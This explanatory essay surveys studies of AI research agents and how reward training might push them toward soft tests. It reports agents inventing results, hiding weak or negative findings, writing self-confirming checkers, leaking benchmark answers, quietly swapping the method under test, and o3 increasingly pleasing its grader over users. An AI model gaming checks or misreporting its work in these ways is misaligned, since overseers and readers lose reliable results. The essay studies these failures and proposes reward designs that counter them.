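In machine learning, a claim that a new method works usually rests on benchmarks, standard datasets with an agreed way of scoring. A researcher who can choose the benchmarks can choose easy ones. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, would do so. They invented a task that could not have been in any model's training data. In it, a program must learn a hidden rule that accepts some sequences of coloured shapes and rejects others. They made 20 datasets, each a little harder than the last, gave them random names, shuffled the list for every run, and asked the system to choose four. In one condition, the list showed the best previous score on each dataset, and easier datasets had higher scores. In the control condition, the list showed no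 scores.

The AI Scientist v2 wrote 1,000 research plans in each condition. Only about a third of the plans named their datasets, and the counts here include just those.

| Difficulty of the chosen datasets | Scores shown | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47% | 18% |
| Moderate | 16% | 18% |
| Standard | 12% | 23% |
| Hard | 9% | 18% |
| Extreme | 16% | 23% |

The scores clearly led the system to favour easy datasets, but it's less clear that this amounts to choosing a soft test. A new method will reach high accuracy more easily on an easy dataset, but it has less room to beat the previous best. The system hadn't run any experiments yet, and it may have taken high scores as a sign that a dataset was well made.

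Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, and in 80% when the scores were hidden. This was careless, but the list was in random order, so it didn't make the tests any easier.

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) report clearer cases of soft tests in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They ran eight systems on 100 tasks each, most of them based on recent papers. For those tasks, they gave the system the earlier findings and the open question but withheld the paper's answer. An agent built on Claude Opus 5 then checked each run's logs, code, data and report for 45 kinds of failure. It judged that in 44.6% of the 800 runs, the planned experiment could hardly refute the hypothesis.

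In one of these runs, GLM-5.2 hypothesised that research combining three technologies was still an emerging field. It would reject this hypothesis only if more than half of the papers it had collected combined all three, and about 0.67% did. In another run, MiniMax M3 compared a simple forecasting model with a neural network, but gave only the simple model recent values of the quantity being forecast. The simple model's average error was 6% and the network's was 49%, so the agent concluded that neural networks were unnecessary. The agent later found that the most useful input was the value from one hour earlier, which only the simple model had.

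### Choosing which results to keep

Machine learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit a method to the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions, and measure the final version once on the test data. If they choose between versions by test score, the winning score will be partly luck.

Both systems in the study by Luo and colleagues run many attempts, and a component of the software picks the most promising. To find out what it bases this choice on, Luo and colleagues took 20 projects, each with five attempts that ranked in the same order on all three parts of the data. They then copied the projects and reversed only the test scores in the copies. Each system chose 200 times from the originals and 200 times from the copies.

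| Attempt chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

This is good evidence of selection by test score, because nothing else differed. A careful researcher should also look for a bug when an attempt does badly in training and very well on the test data, yet The AI Scientist v2 chose such an attempt about half the time. But both systems give the component that selects attempts access to the test scores, so the software's design is partly to blame. Luo and colleagues call this component a reward function, though it doesn't train the model.

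This inflates results more when there is less test data. Suppose five methods are all really 70% accurate and their errors are independent. The highest-scoring one will look about half a percentage point better than it is with 10,000 test examples, and about five points better with 100.

The systems did not always choose the more flattering result. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues gave them two equally sensible measures of accuracy and mislabelled some test data so that one measure came out lower. When the instructions listed one measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it gave the lower score. When they listed the other measure first, it reported both in 17 runs and only the more flattering one in three.

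A reader of the finished paper would have little chance of noticing any of this. Luo and colleagues asked a language model whether projects contained faults like these, when half of them did. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper and 74% when it also saw the logs and code. The researchers had planted some of the faults by hand, so the model's accuracy on naturally occurring ones may differ.

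Reporting can also be selective when the weak results are disclosed. Fei and colleagues found exaggerated claims or concealed negative results in 78.1% of runs. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro announced that its object detector was 9.8 times better than the standard one. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a usable detector should score well above 0.5, the standard detector scored 0.015 and the new one 0.15. The agent acknowledged that the absolute values were low but called the comparison "the robust finding".

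### Results with nothing behind them

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the systems secretly trained on the test data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that a method that hadn't trained on the test data could expect to score at most about 80% or 70%. They found no sign of such training, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth. In these runs it had used only part of the supplied data or had generated its own. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and in one of them it logged faster prototyping as the reason. Neither of its papers mentioned the change, and the papers by The AI Scientist v2 didn't always mention it.

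Fei and colleagues found outright invention of results less often, in 15.6% of runs. In one run, MiniMax M3 was combining the results of several feeding trials and couldn't read the tables in one paper because they were images. It made up plausible averages from an assumed body weight and then reported effect sizes with confidence intervals.

The eight systems differed greatly in how often they invented results, but very little in how often they designed experiments that could hardly fail.

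| Runs out of 100 | Lowest system | Highest system |
|---|---|---|
| Invented results | 3 | 36 |
| Hypothesis the experiment could hardly refute | 40 | 53 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 invented results least often, but in 44 runs both designed experiments that could hardly fail. If this pattern holds, better models will make up fewer results without choosing more severe tests. However, Fei and colleagues' data collection may hide some differences between systems. For most runs, they told the judging agent to find 25 to 40 problems, and software sent back reports that listed too few. A judge with a quota will find more to criticise in a good study than it otherwise would. In a sample of 50 runs, the judge agreed with human experts on 92% of decisions about whether a failure was present, but Fei and colleagues don't give separate figures for each kind of failure.

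Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, found that false claims were common even when scientists had specified the research in detail. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions each follow-up had to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15, with no time limit and up to five rounds to review and improve their work. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check.

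| Problem | Papers affected, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| Data reserved for the final test were used in development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported results for the method used as a baseline | 15 |
| Results written into the code and presented as computed | 2 |

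The most common problems are failures to describe the work accurately. For example, a paper that reported ten repeats when the agent had run three would be false, but the error wouldn't necessarily make the hypothesis look better. Misleading comparisons are closer to protecting a hypothesis, and they affected only 21 papers. The check concerned honesty, and an agent can describe a soft test honestly, so the tests in the other 114 papers weren't necessarily severe.

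A paper failed the integrity check if it failed even one item. When Lee and colleagues relaxed the standard to 90% of the items, 31 papers passed instead of 21. All 31 came from the same three agents: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the strict check, but it was also the judge and may have been lenient towards habits like its own.

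### Incompetence that looks like success

Some studies fail long before the agent has a result to defend. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to turn four machine learning ideas into papers using six agents and a coding assistant. Three failed while the assistant was carrying out the experiments or when the results were evaluated.

In one failed attempt, the idea was to add a particular planning method to a model that learns how its environment behaves. Training was slow, and the assistant reached its usage limits after 1% of the steps. It then rewrote the program around a simpler and more familiar method, which it described as more efficient. The new program might have worked, but it no longer tested the original idea. Trehan and Chopra saw this drift whenever a task was long or difficult, whether or not the results so far had been favourable.

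The agents also tended to declare success after obvious failures. In one case, they announced that a hypothesis had been "successfully validated" because the new method matched an existing one. But the existing method scored less than 10% of its published result, so it was almost certainly broken. A broken baseline is very easy to match, but the agents probably hadn't chosen it for that reason. They had failed to get the baseline working and then didn't account for the failure.

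The fourth attempt became a paper on why a proposed method for detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules doesn't work. It was accepted by a conference for papers with AI first authors, which took 48 of 254 submissions. So a system prone to announcing success can still complete a study with a negative result. But Trehan and Chopra helped by stopping most of the failed experiments themselves and editing the draft to tone down its claims. Four projects with models from 2025 are also not enough to estimate how often such failures occur.

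Checks that cannot fail are another source of false success. Lee and colleagues read the full record of 64 runs and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program tested them at only one. It then wrote a checker that took its list of required runs from that same program, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs had never started. The checker was comparing the program with itself, which is the mistake Roxanne made with the fuel gauge.

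### Finding a flaw and leaving it there

In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues studied, the agent identified a serious flaw during its own review and published the work without fixing it. One agent tested whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast a building's heating and cooling needs better than a neural network baseline. The simple model's error was 22.4% lower, but the network had barely learned anything. The agent wrote in its review that the baseline was "almost certainly broken" and the main finding "uninterpretable", but it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

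The 82.5% needs careful interpretation because the form that the agents filled in had a space for the study's weakest point, which encouraged them to name a flaw when they may have had little time left to fix it. Human authors also list limitations they haven't fixed. Keeping a headline claim that the review has already undermined is a more serious failure.

Lee and colleagues describe a similar case in which the agent's behavior is easier to defend. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline on part of the data but lost to it on the full dataset, missed its efficiency target, and did worse on all three new materials. After substantial attempts to improve the method, the agent wrote a paper reporting these failures. Lee and colleagues count this as giving up too early, since the scientist had asked for a method that met the targets. But an agent that kept trying variations until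 one succeeded would risk a false positive, as does any researcher who repeats an analysis. If a developer used a grade that depends on meeting the targets for training, it would be a support reward, and this agent's honest account of failure would receive little reward.

### Refutations that come too easily

Fei and colleagues define confirmation bias as concentrating on favourable data while ignoring failed checks and contrary evidence, and they found it in 32.2% of runs. In their main example, the agent's headline conclusion was that its hypothesis was *false*. The agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro, used simulated data to test whether a model could detect slipping from sensor readings with more than 85% accuracy. Accuracy reached 100% on the first version of the data. The final version had much fainter slips and heavy noise, and no model exceeded 85% on it.

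The agent's report called it "plausible" that the simulated data were harder than real data, then dismissed the possibility with arguments that didn't address it. The judge concluded that the agent had engineered the negative result. A more charitable reading is that the agent took 100% as a sign that the task was too easy, so it made the task harder and went too far. Either way, it kept an unqualified main claim that the experiment couldn't support.

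Such an experiment is the opposite of a soft test, because the hypothesis would probably fail it even if it were true. Suppose one of the chemist's tests came out negative for 95% of duds, but also for 80% of blockers. A negative result would lower the probability that the compound blocks the enzyme only from 0.60 to 0.56. An agent that wrote "refuted" after that result would be as overconfident as one that wrote "confirmed" after the hypothesis passed the soft test. A reward for supporting the original hypothesis would give the agent no reason to write "refuted", but a reward for reported confidence would.

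Incompetence can produce the same kind of headline. MiniMax M3 tried to reproduce a system that guides a robot in picking objects out of a bin. The published system had trained for 139 rounds on detailed images and succeeded 82% to 91% of the time. The agent trained its version for 12 rounds on tiny images, succeeded 0% of the time, and reported that the hypothesis was false "in its strong form". The agent itself listed these differences in training, so it had enough information to see that the test was unfair.

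### When negative results earn credit

None of these evaluations changed what the systems were rewarded for. Luo and colleagues varied the information the systems received, and the other researchers observed systems on fixed tasks. The evaluations can therefore show how often agents choose soft tests or overstate their results, but not whether a reward caused that behavior.

One large study did change an incentive. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, summarises a preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues about agents that worked for twelve weeks in 35 laboratories. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, and the agents wrote 936 studies, which they shared on a common server and discussed in chat rooms. At some point, negative results began to earn the same credit as positive ones, and agents then cited both equally often. In the first laboratory, 20 of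 the 62 agents made a total of 32 public corrections to their own claims before publication, often within hours of announcing a result. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, compared with 96% of the ordinary psychology papers that Scheel and colleagues examined.

The equal credit probably helped, but Maier doesn't mention a comparison group that kept the old rule. Several other conditions made self-correction easier. Most of the experiments used small language models, so other agents could check a result by running the code with little compute. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. The first laboratory also had a structured process for replicating results. When two language models compared the agents' papers with human preprints, that laboratory's papers scored higher than the human ones, while papers from the other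 34 laboratories scored no better. The low share of supported hypotheses may be partly because many of the hypotheses were poor.

The possibility that someone would really check the work seems to have mattered a great deal. One laboratory founded a journal, and when its referees were unavailable, the agent acting as editor read the code behind three submissions. In each, the code did not match the claims in some serious way, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant.

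Referees who read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. If such a referee decided an agent's reward, the agent would often lose as much reward for admitting a weakness as for hiding it.

The agents also overstated their negative results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was no effect. A small or noisy experiment will often miss a real effect, so these agents were making much the same mistake as the agent that made its slips too faint to detect. People misread null results in the same way, and the agents may have learned the habit from human papers. But they had no reason to unlearn it, because a firm negative conclusion earned as much credit as a firm positive one.

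## Could reward training teach an agent to prefer soft tests?

Suppose a developer trains an agent on the chemist's problem, giving it one point for a positive result and none for a negative one. In each attempt, the agent gets a new compound, chooses the soft test or the severe one, and runs it once. Before training, it picks each test half the time.

In 200 attempts, the agent runs each test about 100 times, earning 89 points with the soft test and 58 with the severe one. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, an attempt that earns a point makes the choice in that attempt slightly more likely, and an attempt that earns nothing changes nothing. So the soft test gets 89 small pushes and the severe test gets 58. If p is the probability of choosing the soft test, the average push towards it is:

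p × (1 − p) × (0.89 − 0.58) = 0.25 × 0.31 ≈ 0.08

This is the gradient of the average reward with respect to the log-odds of the soft test, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Training follows this gradient to increase the reward. The log-odds start at zero. If each update adds the gradient to them, the first update takes the agent from 50% soft tests to 52%, and after about 80 updates it chooses the soft test 95% of the time. A real language model would probably also shift toward the soft test, but at a different speed, because it has billions of parameters and no single one controls this choice.

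Most of the push toward soft tests comes from false hypotheses. With a blocker, the soft test comes out positive 95% of the time and the severe test 90%. With a dud, the figures are 80% and 10%. Duds make up only 40 in 100 compounds, but they account for 0.28 of the 0.31 difference in reward. The push is therefore weaker for an agent with better hypotheses. If 90 in 100 were true, the first push would be only 0.03.

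An agent could come to prefer soft tests without intending to deceive anyone, or even having a concept of a grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, in which a model takes actions that its designers didn't intend but that earn a high reward, from reward-seeking, in which it acts on its reasoning about what would earn a high reward. Meinke's example of hacking without seeking is a famous boat in a video game, which kept spinning because that earned points. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* used a boat game in 2016 to show how a badly specified reward can go wrong. An agent that drifted towards soft tests over 80 small updates would, like the boat, be hacking its reward without seeking it, and it might sincerely describe its experiments as good tests.

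### When the push weakens or reverses

The same calculation works for the other rewards, using the averages for the chemist's two tests.

| What earns the reward | Soft test | Severe test | First push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive result | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.08 towards soft |
| The belief of a reader who takes every test for the severe one | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.06 towards soft |
| An accurate probability that the compound works | 0.60 | 0.60 | None |
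| Reported certainty, when the agent always reports 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | None |
| Accurate certainty in whichever answer is likelier | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.06 towards severe |
| A significant result from a fixed plan (14 soft runs or 3 severe ones) | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.07 towards severe |

Even a reward of one point per positive result can teach an agent to prefer soft tests only if the agent chooses its own tests. If the developer's software assigns them, training can still change which hypotheses the agent proposes or how it describes the results.

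Training would favor soft tests only if the grader also did not discount them. If a positive from the soft test earned less than 0.65 of a point, the severe test would earn more on average, and training would favor it instead. A program that only checks whether the result was positive would not apply this discount, but a reviewer who knows the test's false-positive rate might.

Training must sample both tests, since a reward can't reinforce a choice the agent never makes. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which motivations, as well as which actions, the reward can affect. The number of updates needed depends heavily on the starting rate. An agent that begins by choosing soft tests 1% of the time would need about 350 of the same updates to reach 50%, while one that begins at 0.01% would need about 32,000. Geodesic's *toy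 models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a similarly simple learner to study how a model's starting habits affect the result, including through "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

AI scientists are unlikely to start with so few soft tests. In nearly half of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the planned experiment could hardly refute the hypothesis, so a support reward would have many soft tests to reinforce.

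Training could also teach the agent to ignore a test's result without changing which test it chooses. In *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, Galozy (2026) studies agents that act on information they have gathered about a hidden situation, and proves that, under a certain condition, training for reward makes their actions depend less on what a probe has revealed when some situations are much more common than others. For example, with the chemist's tests, suppose 95 compounds in 100 are blockers and the agent earns a point for each right answer. It would be right 90% of the time if it followed the severe test's result, but 95% of the time if it always answered "blocker". Ignoring the test is sensible there, but an agent that carried the habit over to a field where only 60 in 100 hypotheses are true would be right 60% of the time instead of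 90%.

### What developers reward research agents for

Some developers reward agents for gaining information, as in AR-BED, or for moving towards a known answer, as in ΔBelief-RL. An obvious reward for agents that do machine learning research is a measured improvement in performance.

*AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) describes an agent that edits the program used to train a small language model. The software runs each edited program for five minutes and measures how well the resulting model predicts unseen text, in bits per byte (lower is better). The agent's reward is the best earlier score minus the new one, with penalties for code that doesn't run and for experiments that the software stops early because they look unpromising. The paper's results warrant caution because it reports fine-tuning a closed Claude model and its reward formula has the opposite sign from its algorithm.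 But it clearly illustrates how a developer might set up such a reward.

Each edit implies a hypothesis that the change will improve the model, and the agent gets more reward when the hypothesis is right. This looks like a support reward, but the agent can't choose a soft test because it can't alter the data, the time limit or the scoring. It can only propose changes that are more likely to work. An edit could still score well by luck, particularly over thousands of attempts, because every experiment is scored on the same set of text.

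This reward does discourage one kind of severe test. Suppose the agent makes two changes at once and the score improves. A careful researcher would then undo one of them to find out which mattered. If both had helped, undoing either would lower the score below the best so far, so the agent would lose reward for running the control. Over many attempts, it could learn to keep adding changes without checking why they work.

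Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLLMResearch*, train an agent to choose settings, such as the learning rate or the mixture of training data, for experiments that need a lot of computing. They had already collected results from experiments totaling over a million hours of computing, so the software can look up the outcome of each choice in seconds. The agent has a limited number of trials and receives one reward for the whole series, based on regret, which normally means how far a choice falls short of the best one available. A bad early trial can therefore be worthwhile if it leads the agent to a better setting. This reward is less like a support reward than the one Jain and colleagues describe, in which every disappointing experiment separately lowers the reward.

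Before the reinforcement learning, however, Guo and colleagues trained the agent on examples. If none of 20 attempts found the best settings, they cut the most successful one short, gave a language model the right answer, and had it write the remaining steps towards that answer. In some of its examples, the agent was therefore learning from reasoning that led to a conclusion chosen beforehand, though a correct one. A developer who used the same method with a favoured hypothesis would be teaching something much closer to confirmation bias.

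Agents can also pick experiments by predicted success without reward training. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had language models predict how much each proposed change would improve a system, then used the predictions to select three of every 16 proposals. When the models had records of earlier experiments from the same setting, the improvement lost by missing the best proposal fell by an average of 58%.

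This is a sensible way to use a small budget, but it corrects only one kind of mistake. In one case, a simple statistical method predicted that a change would help because similar changes had usually helped elsewhere, but the change made the model worse. An agent that made this mistake would discover it by running the experiment. If it wrongly predicted that a good change would fail, it would never run the experiment or discover the mistake. Wang and colleagues could measure both kinds of mistake because they already had results for the proposals they tested. They hope to train dedicated prediction models on such records. If they rewarded accuracy, including on experiments expected to fail, the training wouldn't favour optimistic predictions.

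In many fields, no single number can measure success, so a developer might ask scientists to rate ideas. Bao and colleagues used scientists' ratings of hypotheses to train a reward model, which predicts which of two outputs people would rate higher. The model learns to score each hypothesis, and the larger the gap between two scores, the more confident its prediction. It agreed with the scientists more often than the best existing judge models did, by up to 27%.

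A developer could use these scores to train an AI scientist. This would resemble a publication reward based on reviewers' opinions, except that the raters judge the idea before anyone has tested it. The effect would depend heavily on which ratings the developer used. Bao and colleagues trained their reward model on ratings of novelty, feasibility and the probability of being true. In their analysis of which hypotheses scientists would be willing to pursue, the rated probability of being true mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own.

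A reward based on willingness to pursue an idea would therefore push the agent towards safe hypotheses. It wouldn't directly favour soft tests, and a probable hypothesis is more likely to survive a severe test. But if the chemist gives the hypothesis a starting probability of 0.95 instead of 0.60, the expected information from the severe test falls from 0.51 bits to 0.12. An agent could run a severe test every time and still learn little, because it picked claims that hardly anyone doubted.

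Using a language model as the judge would create a different problem. Bao and colleagues found that such judges placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists rated weak ideas harshly. The judges also rated hypotheses written by language models as more novel than the scientists' own. A judge like this would reward a weak hypothesis almost as much as a strong one.

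### Training models to please the grader

Besides a preference for one kind of test, a model might learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and providing it. This is called reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the behaviour the developer intends, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that follows the developer's intent.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to test whether a model gives more weight to its grader's preferences or its users' preferences. The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and papers. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed.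 Both copies then do ordinary programming tasks. If each tends to use the style it has learned its grader prefers, the model gives the grader more weight than the users.

The documents must describe opposing preferences, because when they described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues also kept the preferences out of the prompt, since a capable model may recognise the conflict as a test. To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

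They then applied it to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

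In one task, the model had promised to be honest and could complete the work only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late model already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. By analogy, telling a reward-seeking AI scientist that its grader rewards severe tests might make it run them, at least while it believes someone is grading.

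Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. So training a model to exploit one kind of grader may make it more responsive to graders in general.

These results come mainly from coding, where unit tests and similar cues often show what the grader will reward, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Choosing a quotation mark is very different from choosing an experiment. The increase also comes from one training run of one model, so it may not be a general effect of reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect during a training course but did not find it. The replication used Olmo 3,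 an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. This one small replication doesn't overturn the o3 result, since the two models and their training differ in many ways, but it suggests that reward-seeking isn't inevitable.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The chemist's push of 0.08, which is the covariance between choosing the soft test and earning a point, is a very simple example of such a pressure. The difference between o3 and Olmo 3 may be due to how varied their training was. *Physics of RL* proposes, based on a toy model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, the rarer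 reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to take over.

This seems plausible for an AI scientist too. An agent trained only on enzyme assays could learn which assay usually comes out positive. That wouldn't help it in astronomy, but asking what the grader wants to see would help in both fields. Training the agent across many sciences to make it a better scientist might therefore also make it more likely to learn to ask what the grader wants. Whether it then chose soft tests would depend on what it believed about the grader.

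### An experiment that would settle it

Jain et al. and Guo et al. train agents to choose experiments, and Højmark et al. measure whether models serve their graders. None of these studies gives an agent a support reward and then measures whether it prefers soft tests. That experiment could use simulated compounds, which would make it fairly inexpensive and let the experimenter know which hypotheses are true and how severe each test is.

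The experimenter would train copies of the same model on the same tasks with three different rewards. The first copy would earn a point for each positive result. The second would earn a reward equal to how certain the result makes the likelier answer. Software would compute this from the raw result, so the agent couldn't raise it by exaggerating. The third would earn a point when a reviewer model accepted its write-up. Every task would offer a severe test and a soft one at the same cost, with their names and order shuffled. The theory predicts that the first copy will move towards soft tests and the second towards severe ones. The third could move in either direction, depending on whether the reviewer considers false-positive rates.

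After training, all three copies and the untrained model would choose tests for new compounds, with no score and no mention of a grader. Reliably detecting a shift from 50% soft tests to 60% would take about 390 choices from each model. But chance differences in a training run could affect all of that model's choices, so the experimenter should repeat each kind of training several times. If every copy moved towards soft tests by the same amount, the cause would be something common to all the training rather than the support reward.

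To find out what the agent had learned, the experimenter should also include some tasks with a test that duds nearly always fail but most blockers fail too. An agent that avoids bad news should avoid this test even more than the severe one, while an agent that merely prefers uninformative tests might choose it. The experimenter should also ask the agent to estimate each test's false-positive rate, in case it has misjudged the soft test. The new tasks should include some from other fields, such as choosing a benchmark for a machine learning method, to see whether the preference carries over.

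The design by Højmark and colleagues could separate a habit from reward-seeking. The experimenter would make two copies of the copy trained on positive results and give each a different set of documents. One set would describe a grader that rewards positive results and scientists who want severe tests. The other would describe a grader that rewards severe tests and scientists who want positive results. An agent with a fixed habit would choose the soft test in both cases, while a reward-seeker would switch to the severe test when it believed the grader rewarded it.

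## Which rewards and rules make refutation worth seeking?

A developer can reverse the push towards soft tests by charging the agent for positives that turn out to be false. Suppose the agent earns one point for each positive result, as before, but loses c points whenever the compound is really a dud. In 100 compounds, the soft test passes 32 duds and the severe test passes 4, so the average rewards are:

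Soft test: 0.89 − 0.32c

Severe test: 0.58 − 0.04c

The two tests earn the same when the penalty c is 0.31 ÷ 0.28, or about 1.11, and above that the severe test earns more. With a penalty of 2, the severe test earns 0.50 and the soft test earns 0.25. A penalty of 1, which just takes back the point for a false positive, isn't quite enough. The soft test would still lead by 0.57 to 0.54 because it misses fewer blockers.

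The right penalty depends on how good the agent's hypotheses are. If 90 of the 100 compounds were blockers, there would be fewer duds to penalise, so the penalty would have to exceed 1.64. If only 10 were blockers, the severe test would pass nine blockers and nine duds. With a penalty above 2, the agent would then lose reward on average even with the severe test, and would do better to test nothing.

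The developer also has to know which positives are false. A simulation can supply that information, but in real research someone has to repeat the experiment, and the repeat can be wrong too. If a laboratory checked every positive with a fresh run of the severe test and penalized the agent for each positive that failed, the penalty would have to exceed 1.22. If it checked only one positive in ten, at random, the penalty would have to exceed 12.2. Neither penalty would help with a compound that bleaches the dye, because the repeat would also come out positive.

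A proper scoring rule can also favour the severe test without a separate penalty, if the grader scores the agent's stated probability against an outcome the agent doesn't control. But here too the grader needs the truth or a replication to score against, and the rule doesn't stop the agent from picking easy hypotheses.

### Charging for every test

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) studies a charge that the agent pays for every experiment, so imposing it doesn't require knowing the truth. In the paper's example, a drug company pays $10 million for a trial that leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million and doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. If companies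 then tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective, even though the statistical standard hadn't changed.

Their remedy is to cap the reward so that testing a false claim never earns more, on average, than the points deducted for running the test. Suppose each of the chemist's tests deducts one point. A dud passes the severe test one time in ten and the soft test eight times in ten, so a positive result can earn up to 10 points on the severe test but only 1.25 on the soft one. After the deduction, the chemist expects to gain 4.8 points from the severe test and 0.11 from the soft one. A chemist who knows that the compound is a dud expects to gain nothing from either.

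The grader still has to know how often duds pass each test. In the model that Bates and colleagues use, the agent can't secretly influence the result. Without that restriction, an agent could announce the severe test, secretly run the soft one, and collect 10 points for a dud 80% of the time.

### Evidence that survives stopping early

Dividing the reward in such a scheme by the cost of the test gives what statisticians call an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no real effect. According to *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026), the agent's expected profit is the average e-value minus 1, multiplied by the cost of the test. The agent therefore can't expect to profit from a false claim. The same limit on the average also limits the chance of a false positive, because a quantity that is never negative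 and averages at most 1 can reach 20 no more than 5% of the time.

The chemist can get an e-value by dividing the likelihood of a result if the effect is real by its likelihood if there is no effect. A positive from the severe test gives 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, and a negative gives 1/9. A positive from the soft test gives only 1.19. The chemist multiplies the e-values from successive runs and can claim an effect once the product reaches 20. That takes two positives in a row with the severe test and 18 with the soft one.

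Unlike a p-value, the product remains valid whenever the chemist stops, even if they stop because the evidence looks good. The drawback of this protection, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) points out, is that e-values miss more real effects than a test with a fixed plan.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built an AI scientist around this idea and named it POPPER. One agent derives a measurable consequence of the hypothesis and designs a test of it. A second agent runs the test on existing datasets and returns a p-value. The software converts this to an e-value:

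e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

If κ is one half, this is 0.5 ÷ √p, so a p-value of 1 halves the evidence and a p-value of 0.0001 multiplies it by 50. In one run, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates an immune signal called interleukin-2. The first test's p-value of 1 gave 0.5, and the second's p-value of 0.0088 raised the product to 2.67. The third test produced no p-value, which seems to have halved the product, and the fourth had a p-value of 0.00047, which raised it to 30.78. Huang and colleagues allowed a 10% error rate, so POPPER could stop once the product reached 10 and accept the hypothesis.

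The guarantee requires three things. If there is no effect, there must also be none in any of the smaller claims that the tests examine. The design agent must choose each test without seeing the data that test will use, so it sees only the column names and descriptions. The decision to stop testing may depend only on data already used.

Language models can easily break the first requirement by proposing irrelevant tests, so another model checks each proposed test for relevance. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of this check using shuffled data with no real relationships.

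| False positives (target 10%) | Hypotheses from six fields | Genes and interleukin-2 | Genes and interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| With a traditional way of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

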